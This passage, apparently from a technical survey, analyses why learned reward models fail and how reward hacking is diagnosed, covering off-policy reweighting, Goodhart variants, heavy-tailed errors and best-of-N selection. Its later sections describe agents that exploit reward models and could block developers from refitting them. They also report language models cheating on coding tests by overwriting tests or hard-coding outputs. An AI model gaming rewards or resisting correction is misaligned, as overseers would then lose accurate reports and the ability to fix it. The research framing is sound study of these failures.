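The inequality holds by definition, because θ_now has the lowest possible loss on the current responses. Equality holds at the start of training, when the two policies are the same, but typically not afterwards. More labels on the base policy's responses bring the fitted parameters closer to θ_base, not θ_now, so even unlimited data of this kind would leave an error. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. Policy updates depend on the reward model's scores, so they generally become inconsistent as well.

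Suppose, for example, that raters judge answers only by length. An answer of x hundred words deserves a score of 4x − x², so answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words deserve 3, 4, 3 and 0. The reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a single number, s. In 99% of the comparisons, raters choose between a 100-word answer and a 200-word answer, and in the other 1% they choose between a 300-word answer and a 400-word answer.

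With unlimited labels, the best value of s is 0.97, so the reward model always scores longer answers higher, and training on it pushes the policy towards them. Once 99% of the comparisons between the policy's own responses would be between a 300-word answer and a 400-word one, the best value of s is −2.86. On these comparisons, the old value has an average loss of 1.24, compared with 0.21 for the new one. The reward model therefore steers the policy towards 400-word answers, which are worth 0, even though the raters never changed their standard.

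### Reweighting the old comparisons

One remedy is to have raters label the new responses. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels and give more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a comparison between responses y₁ and y₂, the importance weight is

w = [now(y₁)/base(y₁)] × [now(y₂)/base(y₂)],

where now(y) and base(y) are the probabilities of y under the current policy and the base policy. The corrected reward model minimises the average of w times the usual loss over the original comparisons. In the example of answer lengths, each comparison of 300 with 400 words would count 99 times and each comparison of 100 with 200 words about 0.01 times. The best value of s would move from 0.97 to −2.86 without a single new label.

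This correction is exact only if the developer refits the reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much computation. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) therefore works in stages. The policy trains on 100,000 responses, the developer refits the reward model with new weights, and training resumes. At each new stage, OCRM also measures the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage rather than from the base policy.

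Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem where each action was a pair of numbers and the reward model was a small network with four hidden units. The true reward had many peaks and dips that this network could not reproduce. Under standard training, the policy improved at first and then stalled, while three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum.

They then trained language models to summarise posts and to answer chat prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of raters. The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained policy's response above a reference response from the data set.

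| Task and model | Base policy | Standard reinforcement learning | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
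| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat standard reinforcement learning in every row, with larger gains on summaries than on chat. The first row is an average of three runs, and each other row is a single run. The large gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to standard reinforcement learning doing poorly, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. A separate test on summaries used the language model GPT-4.1 nano for both the training labels and the final judgments. In that test, three stages of OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

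It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. Very uneven weights make the fit depend on a few comparisons, so in the language experiments Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. Whole responses can have extreme probability ratios, but this shrinks even a weight of e¹⁰⁰ to about 1.11. The corrected reward model was therefore fitted to a mix of comparisons close to the original.

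A separate set of single runs on summaries with Pythia 1B supports the same conclusion. Standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the KL penalty's reference point, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The difference between 67.5% and 68.6% is smaller than the variation between runs in the main results, so most of the two-stage gain may come from the new reference point. The three-stage result is better evidence that the refitted reward model also helps, though it too is a single run. Weakening the KL penalty in standard training helped less than the full method.

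OCRM seems to be a useful training method, but only the toy problem, where the weights were not flattened, tests the theory directly. The theory explains why flattening was necessary. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the corrected model's excess loss. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rises tenfold, keeping the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

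### When shift does no harm

The argument depends on the second premise, that no setting of the parameters is exactly right. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed why in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, the paper that introduced the reweighting. His result is now standard in work on covariate shift.

Suppose the reward model for answer lengths has two parameters, a and b, and scores an answer of x hundred words as ax + bx². Matching the raters on 100 against 200 words requires a + 3b = 1, and matching them on 300 against 400 words requires a + 7b = −3. Only a = 4 and b = −1 satisfy both equations, and they reproduce the true score exactly. With unlimited labels, the frequency of each comparison makes no difference as long as both occur.

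Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short general proof that weights are unnecessary under a shift if the true parameters are available. For any one comparison, the expected loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the raters' actual probability, because any other prediction adds a positive KL divergence. The true parameters therefore achieve the lowest expected loss on every comparison at once. A shift changes only how much each comparison counts towards the average, so the same parameters remain the best choice.

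The training data also have to cover the new outcomes. If raters never compare 300-word answers with 400-word ones, the only remaining constraint is a + 3b = 1. The true values satisfy it, but so do a = 1 and b = 0, which make the reward rise with length without limit. The reward model might therefore not learn the true values, even though it can represent them.

The requirement for overlap guarantees very little in practice for language models, although they always meet it formally. They assign every possible response some probability above zero, so the base policy could have produced any response that the current policy can. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 pairs of responses for training. If a kind of response has a base probability of one in a billion, the chance that it appears even once in those pairs is about 0.06%. If it doesn't appear, reweighting the pairs can't account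 for it.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, uses a more informative measure. It divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability in the data, then averages this ratio over the policy's responses. The average is 1 if the two distributions match. In the four-answer example, with the base policy's probabilities in place of the data's, the average reaches about 770 at a beta of 0.25, almost entirely because of the odd string. Global coverage, the strictest condition the survey describes, requires a single upper limit on this average that holds for all possible policies. For text, any such limit would be enormous, because a policy could give the same very rare response every time.

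### Where the claim stops

Even where the argument from distribution shift works, it assumes that the label standard is right. The full importance weight for a comparison includes the probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂, once for the old data and once for the new, and these cancel because the raters' standard is the same in both. The weights can therefore correct the gap between the evaluator and the raters, E − L, but not the gap between the raters and the target, L − V.

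Experiments with a gold model have the same limitation, because the gold reward is by design both the standard for the labels and the target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people actually want is a second source of over-optimisation, which their setup does not capture. Their riddle is a small example of this mismatch. The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole (0.55) above the sponge (0.48). A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would make the same mistake, which would count as a success in the experiment.

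Distribution shift therefore cannot explain specification errors, such as raters' preference for sycophantic answers or the format rule that rewarded extra reasoning blocks. Optimisation that exploits either error is still reward hacking.

The argument is also incomplete for learned rewards with correct labels, because it covers only the error that remains after unlimited labelling, and real reward models seem to be some way from that limit. When Gao and colleagues held the proxy at 12 million parameters and added comparisons, the gold reward improved. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the peak gold reward was still rising at 300,000 comparisons. If the imperfect match between network and raters were the whole problem, extra comparisons from the base policy would have stopped helping once the network reached its best fit to those comparisons.

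Gao and colleagues' curves also fit two explanations of why larger proxies help. A larger network may come closer to reproducing the gold model exactly, which would weaken the second premise, or it may extrapolate better from the same limited data.

The claim is most convincing as an explanation of how a learned reward fails when its labels are correct and optimisation makes unfamiliar responses common. It is too narrow to explain reward hacking in general.

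### Errors that an agent can find by planning

Correct labels may not be enough to make a learned reward safe, even if developers keep adding them. Suppose the designers can judge any outcome perfectly, but doing so at every training step is impractical. They train a reward model on a sample of their judgements, and the agent pursues exactly what the reward model scores highly. Although the labelling standard matches the designers' target for every outcome, the reward model will probably still be wrong about some outcomes that nobody has labelled.

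In ordinary training, the policy has to produce an outcome that the evaluator overrates before training can reinforce it, which gives some protection against very rare errors. Planning removes this protection because an agent with a good model of the world can work out which actions lead to a high score without having tried them. In an extreme case, the agent could obtain the reward model's parameters, search directly for the inputs with the highest scores, and plan how to bring them about.

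Researchers have run a similar search on image classifiers. When they adjust an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result often doesn't look like a dog. Far more possible inputs are unlike the training data than like it, so the highest-scoring input may well be a strange one. However, networks do generalise to some extent, and a good enough reward model might give its highest scores to outcomes that are at least close to good ones. How good it would have to be is an open question.

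The usual remedy is to label new outcomes as they appear and refit the reward model during training. This works if the first exploit does limited damage, because the developers can correct the score before the exploit becomes common. It comes too late if the first exploit is catastrophic. Refitting could also give an agent an incentive to prevent the developers from correcting the reward model. If the agent plans to maximise future reward as the current model scores it, a plan that blocks refitting may score higher than one that allows it.

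This argument depends on three strong assumptions: the agent can predict the reward model's scores on outcomes the agent has never produced, it can achieve the outcome that the reward model overrates, and the harm occurs before anyone can intervene. The last assumption usually fails for a chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting on them. It is more plausible for an agent that can take irreversible actions on its own.

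The smooth curves from Gao and colleagues are little reassurance here, because the researchers judged that the models they used in 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

People who accept the argument can still disagree about what kind of failure it describes. AI safety researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which concerns whether the training signal rewards the right thing, from inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system learns what the signal was meant to teach. If the reward model is the training signal, the agent's exploit is an outer alignment failure, because the agent did what earned reward. But the reward model is also a trained system, and although its training labels were correct, it learned to score some unfamiliar outcomes wrongly. The exploit can therefore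 also be seen as an inner alignment failure of the reward model, or of the agent and the reward model considered as one system.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently, but the second description is more useful for fixing the problem because it places the fault between the labels and the evaluator, in E − L. The raters' instructions contain no mistake in this case, but a developer who accepted the first description might spend a long time looking for one there.

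## Selecting on random error among familiar outcomes

An evaluator's scores contain some random error even when the label standard is right and every outcome is familiar. The response with the highest score is likely to be one whose error raised its score, so it can be worse than the developer expected.

Suppose that L equals V, that the values of the base policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the evaluator adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. In best-of-100 selection, the winner's average score is 3.55 but its average value is only 1.77, and the difference is due to the evaluator's error. A perfect evaluator would have picked a response with an average value of 2.51. Selection still helped a good deal, since a random response has an average value of 0, so this is disappointment but not reward hacking.

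### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, as in the best-of-100 example. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outcomes into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

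Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of the extremal form. The proxy may be too simple, like the reward model that scored answers by length alone, so that it fits only the range in which people observed it. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was built for.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart describe how errors are spread over outcomes, whereas the split at L describes where the errors come from. For many learned evaluators, regressional Goodhart corresponds to fitting error and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation error, but this does not hold in general. The blocked on-ramps in the traffic simulator are extremal, because average speed tracked commuting times in ordinary driving, yet the error was a specification error. And if raters' verdicts scattered at random around the target,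 an evaluator that reproduced them perfectly would have no fitting error but would still suffer from regressional Goodhart.

(Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal form, in which raising the proxy does not raise the goal because the two merely share a cause. Gao and colleagues expect it to look like the regressional form in their over-optimisation curves, so the shape of a curve would not reveal it.)

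*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"), while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided". Both are right. In the example, the developer can apply Bayes' rule by halving every score, which gives a correct expectation of 1.77 for the winner. But halving leaves the order unchanged, so the same response wins and the loss relative to a perfect evaluator remains.

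Bayes' rule changes the choice only if the evaluator is less reliable on some responses than on others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies a value of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 implies a value of 2, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice. To use this correction, the developer must know how large the error is on each kind of response.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

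Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examine when best-of-N selection stops helping. Rank the base policy's responses to a prompt by score, and let u be the share of responses that a given response outscores. Let Q(u) be the average true value of responses at that rank. The average value of the selected response is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

V(N) is an average of Q over all ranks, with each rank weighted by how likely the winner is to come from it. A response at rank u wins if the other N − 1 samples all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). The factor N appears because any of the N samples could be the winner. Gui and colleagues use this identity, which was already standard, to build a test for reward models.

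As N grows, the weight moves quickly to the top. The share of the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for a single sample, 10% at N = 10, 47% at N = 64 (Gui and colleagues round this to half) and 92% at N = 256. Suppose Q(u) = u, so the ranking is informative throughout. Now suppose instead that the top 1% of responses by score are worthless and the rest are unchanged.

| N | V(N), informative throughout | V(N), top 1% worthless |
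|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The fault lowers the average over all responses by only 0.01, which a standard accuracy test would barely detect, but it removes almost all the benefit of selection at N = 64.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can never change direction more times than Q, so a decline in best-of-N means that Q falls somewhere. An extra sample matters most near rank N/(N + 1), so the N at which the decline begins indicates roughly how far up the ranking the fault lies. A curve that rises up to N = 100 may still fall by N = 10,000, because a fault in the top 0.01% would barely affect the curve at N = 100.

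All the candidates come from the base policy, but some may be unfamiliar to the evaluator. A large enough sample will include responses as rare as the odd string in the earlier example. A decline that begins at a very large N may therefore come from extrapolation error rather than random error on familiar responses.

### How the size of the luck is distributed

Whether random error can cause a decline depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose half of the responses are right (worth 1) and half are wrong (worth 0), and each score is the response's value plus a random error. The table shows the probability that a response with a given score is right, for several error distributions.

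| Error | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 0.82 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 if right and 2 if wrong | 0.67 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

A wrong response needs an error one unit larger than a right response does to reach the same score. With Gaussian error, that extra unit becomes less and less likely as the score rises, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With Laplace error, whose tails fall exponentially, the extra unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor however high the score is. With a heavy-tailed error, such as Student's t, the tails fall more slowly than any exponential, so adding one unit to an already very large error barely reduces its likelihood, and an extreme score is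 almost no evidence either way.

Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-N when true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. With Gaussian error, V(N) keeps improving towards the best possible value. With Laplace error, it levels off. With heavy-tailed error, it eventually returns to the prior mean, the average value of a random response. For the Student's t example in the table, the best N is 11.

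Their simulations agreed with this, within limits. Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom is formally heavy-tailed, but its curve was still rising at N = 512, the largest value they tried.

Independent error of these three kinds never makes selection worse than choosing at random. However, in the last row of the table, the error is Gaussian and averages zero for right and wrong responses alike but varies more for wrong ones, so the highest scores belong almost entirely to wrong responses. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can then do worse than random selection. In one of their simulations, the evaluator ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time and selection still got worse at large N. If the outcome falls below the base policy's average, this is reward hacking even though the label standard is correct and the outcomes are familiar.

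### Real reward models

For real data, Gui and colleagues used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, written by four language models. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They scored the responses with 13 reward models, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring responses with that of all 32.

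The top four reward models did worse in only six combinations, all in programming. The table shows how often each of these models ranked programs correctly (guessing would give 0.5), the best value of N, and how many percentage points of correctness raising N from that value to 32 lost.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Loss at N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 |
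| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 |

These are poor examples of a ranking that is good overall but bad at the top, because the reward models ranked programs at about chance or worse throughout. Symmetric random error can lower ranking accuracy to 0.5 but not below it, so Starling's 0.39 suggests a systematic preference for wrong programs. The wrong programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and to define the requested function. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the preference came from the raters or the networks.

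The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus ranked highest were 13.0 points more correct than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less correct when Claude 3 Haiku did. An N that is safe for one policy may therefore be unsafe for another. With only 32 responses per prompt, the study also could not have detected a fault confined to the top 1% of responses.

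### An answer without its question

Gui and colleagues examined higher-ranked answers in a separate experiment. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Reward models scored the same answers in different input formats, so any change in the curve had to come from the scores.

Correctness clearly declined with one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, when it received the answers without the questions. The table shows its results in each format, including the drop from the best N to N = 256.

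| Input | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Fall by N = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.74 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 0.58 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question replaced by "[Question omitted]" | 0.70 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Question from a different problem | 0.61 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The answer-only format withheld the question and also presented the answer as the user's message. When the question was omitted but the answer stayed in the assistant's reply, where a reward model normally receives it, the decline almost disappeared. The lack of a question to grade against therefore seems to explain little of the decline, and Gui and colleagues regard the change of role as an important confound.

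This looks more like an input shift than random error among familiar cases. The answers stayed the same, so there was a shift only if we count everything the evaluator receives as part of the case, including the layout of the conversation. If we do, the reward model's training data probably contained nothing like a mathematical answer in the user's message, and the scoring errors are extrapolation errors that selection then exploited. The shift was not policy-induced, because no policy had changed.

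Input shift alone is not enough to explain the decline, though. Replacing the question with a placeholder or with a question from the wrong problem presumably also makes the input unfamiliar, yet neither change produced a confirmed decline. The three other reward models showed no confirmed decline on answer-only input, and none of the four showed one on GSM8K, a set of easier problems. This one case shows at most that this reward model was sensitive to this change of format.

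### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Theorists had connected heavy tails with Goodhart's law before this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

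*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to the KL penalty. It proves that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a response from the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, which makes the average score 1.5. A new policy raises that probability to 1/t for one chosen t, without changing the relative probabilities among responses above t or among the rest. At t = 1,000, the share of responses scoring above 1,000 rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This doubles the average score to 3, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. At t = 1,000,000, the average still doubles and the divergence falls to 0.00003.

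If those extreme scores are errors, the developer has gained nothing, because nearly all responses are the same as before. With an exponential tail, where a score above t has probability e^(−t), moving one response in a thousand above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 0.99, so the trick is no longer possible with almost no divergence.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result catastrophic, though in the theorem the true value ends up about the same as the base policy's. They also note that the theorem proves only that policies with this outcome exist, and that training may not find them. They prove that when error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

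They then tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, while scores for random token strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found no danger of this kind. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and it measured the tails of scores, not of errors.

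Gao and colleagues had already observed over-optimisation with ordinary reward models, even though light-tailed error should not cause it if the error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the two are not independent in practice. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of true value but is present only for middling responses. The highest scores then go to middling responses, and the average value of the selected responses falls back to that of a random response.

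Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. In one of their cases, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. So a developer who knows only that a reward model's errors are light-tailed cannot conclude that optimising it is safe.

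### Other divergences

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that increase more when a policy makes a rare response much more common. The order-2 version is ln(1 + χ²), with the same χ² as in the regulariser from Laidlaw and colleagues. For the policy that doubled the average score, it is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, so it rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, limiting this divergence also limits how far the average score can rise.

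They trained a small language model to test this. Because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, and used a stronger reward model's score as the gold reward. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The pattern was similar when the policy attacked a reward model with nonsensical token sequences.

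The comparison may overstate the benefit of the new penalties. All the runs used a beta of 1, and for any policy the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL divergence. Part of the benefit could therefore come from a stricter penalty, which a higher beta on the KL penalty would also provide. The theorem limits the proxy reward but does not guarantee that the target improves.

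### What limits on optimisation achieve

KL penalties, early stopping and caps on N all limit how much more common a high-scoring response can become, whether its score reflects quality, flattery that raters like, luck or an unfamiliar string. They therefore help a developer who does not yet know what is wrong with an evaluator, but they don't correct any wrong scores. In the earlier four-answer example, even the best beta left 44% of answers wrong, while correcting both scores reduced that to 4%.

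A limit also gives up real improvement. In the example at the start of this section, capping N at 10 lowers the winner's average value from 1.77, its level at N = 100, to 1.09. The cap prevents no harm, because selection never becomes counterproductive when the error is independent and Gaussian. Halving the standard deviation of the error would instead raise the winner's average value at N = 100 to 2.24.

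Gui and colleagues tested caps on their 65 combinations, using half of the prompts to choose a cap and the other half to check it. They imposed a cap only where the top four responses were less correct than average. This raised correctness by 0.9 points overall and by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, compared with always using N = 32. A softer rule that sometimes picked lower-ranked responses did about as well, as did using ordinary ranking accuracy to predict where a cap would help.

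To set such a cap, the developer needs correct labels for a sample of responses. Early stopping requires them too, since the proxy reward keeps rising after the target peaks. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid the need for labels by adjusting the caution for each prompt based on the shape of the scores. Their method is less cautious when high scores are rare, because too much caution would miss the few outstanding responses, and more cautious when many responses score near the maximum. (They call the latter a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues use the term in a different sense.) Hsu and colleagues report gains over fixed rules. However, when Gui and colleagues tried a simpler measure based only on the spread of the top scores, it did worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help.

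Developers can also clip rewards to a fixed range, which rules out the extreme scores that make a KL penalty ineffective. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can do harm when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range, so clipping would have introduced a specification error.

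## How to tell the failures apart

Capping optimisation reduces the damage from a wrong score but doesn't show why the score is wrong, which developers need to know before they can choose a lasting repair.

### Why the curves look alike

The usual warning sign, a rising proxy reward with a falling target, suggests that optimisation is exploiting an error, but not which kind.

In the four-answer example, the average score depends on the policy and E, and the average of the target depends on the policy and V. The optimal policy depends on the base policy, beta and E. None of these depends on L. Raters would give the odd string D a 0, so its unearned score of 3 is extrapolation error. If raters would give D a 3, the error would be specification error, but the score and target curves would stay the same at every beta. Even a developer who tracked the score and the target perfectly could not tell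 these two causes apart from the curves alone.

Random error can produce the same curves if it varies more among bad responses. Gans also describes a case where a spurious feature accompanies quality in the preference data but not in deployment. Optimisation then lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call the four Goodhart categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and require evidence of the mechanism itself before anyone assigns a failure to a category. Gui and colleagues needed such evidence for their one clear decline on mathematics. They had to change the input format to discover that the layout of the conversation mattered.

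### Was the score wrong at all?

A diagnosis should start with individual failures and the scores they received. If the evaluator scored them low, its scores were correct and the policy may be at fault.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, shows why behaviour alone can't distinguish the two failures. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal, eight steps away, earns 10, each earlier step costs 0.1, and falling into a pit ends the episode with a penalty of 10. When Jueng changed the penalty to a reward of 5, and then to a reward of 20, the agent learned to head for a pit in all ten runs at each setting.

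Rewards in this world lose 5% of their value with each step of delay, so the route from the start to the goal is worth 6.38. The route to the nearest pit is worth 4.00 when the pit's reward is 5 and 16.86 when it is 20, and it is worth more than the route to the goal once the pit's reward exceeds 7.774. When the pit's reward was 20, the agent had found the best policy for a bad reward. When it was 5, the route to the goal was still worth more under the written reward, but the pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely explored far enough to learn what the goal was worth.

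Jueng calls the failure with a pit reward of 20 reward misspecification and the failure with a pit reward of 5 an exploration failure, after first misreading the second as reward hacking. But a reward of 5 for a pit is still a mistake if the designers want the agent to avoid pits, and the same algorithm learned to reach the goal under the original penalty. The failure at 5 therefore required both the wrong reward and weak exploration.

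Nobody can compute the best policy for a chatbot, but a developer can score a known good answer to the prompt that produced the failure. If the good answer scores higher than the failure, the evaluator ranks that pair correctly, but it may still be at fault. In the drawer task from Luo and colleagues, opening the wrong drawer became more common even though successes scored slightly higher on average.

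The developer also needs a reference that separates bad actions from bad situations. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language-model rewards in competitive games, rechecked 9,954 reward scores against such a reference. Of 3,444 avoidable errors, 556 (16%) had positive scores, which is good evidence of a faulty reward. Of 471 forced losses, where the player was going to lose anyway, 52 also had positive scores, but these are harder to call wrong. A check based only on who lost would have mixed the two groups.

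### When the policy learned the wrong goal

The standard example of a correct score and a faulty policy comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

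They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Collecting the coin and running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward didn't favour learning one over the other. The reward was correct both in training and in the test, where missing the coin earned nothing.

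In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as having misgeneralised if its test reward is low and a policy that pursues some reward explains its behaviour better than an unoptimised policy does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this definition doesn't specify what counts as low. This matters in borderline cases, since an agent that ignores coins will still run into some. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often that would happen and used the estimate as a baseline.

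Changing the training levels while keeping the reward fixed can show which of the two caused the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Rewriting the reward in response to the original failure would therefore have been the wrong fix.

Even here, the diagnosis depends on knowing what the designers wanted. In a second game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things. The training reward was consistent with both goals.

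### When the model cheats on a stated task

The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of "reward hacking". In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the training reward scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. For example, it may overwrite the test functions or write a program that only returns the expected outputs for the listed test cases.

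A model can exploit its training reward without cheating on a stated task, as when it learns flattery from a reward model. It can also cheat on a test that never contributed to its training. The test then gives a wrong score, but correcting it would fix only the measurement, and the model might cheat on the next test. Diagnosing the failure therefore requires the training history as well as the transcript. The post gives the example of a paper that explained specification gaming through cases of faulty training rewards, then showed models cheating at chess without examining their training.

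The distinction would be less clear for a model that infers how training scores it and cares about that score for its own sake. Such a model would treat training itself as a task to game. The post argues that researchers have not yet observed such a model, and that definitions should not assume one exists.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* shows that training a model on honest answers can make it game tasks more often. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant making such exceptions, and 28% of its programs made them.

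The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and used a language model as a judge to select the honest ones. They also inspected the answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt that had urged cheating. The model then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they fine-tuned it on honest answers with the system prompt still in place, it cheated less often.

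The likely explanation is that fine-tuning reinforced the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a wrong test. The researchers did not train on the answers alone, which would have tested this explanation directly.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, leaving out the system prompt produced more cheating than keeping it. Hidden quirks passed between copies of one model therefore cannot fully explain the effect. The study covers only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

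The post distinguishes its result from goal misgeneralisation because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. A commenter objected that training had filtered out every cheat while testing had not, which is another kind of distribution shift. Both points are correct, because the distribution of responses changed even though the distribution of problems did not. The description "perfect labels" also applies only to the final programs. No label judged the reasoning, so if the case is the whole response, the labels covered only part of it.

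### What cheating does to a measurement

Task gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

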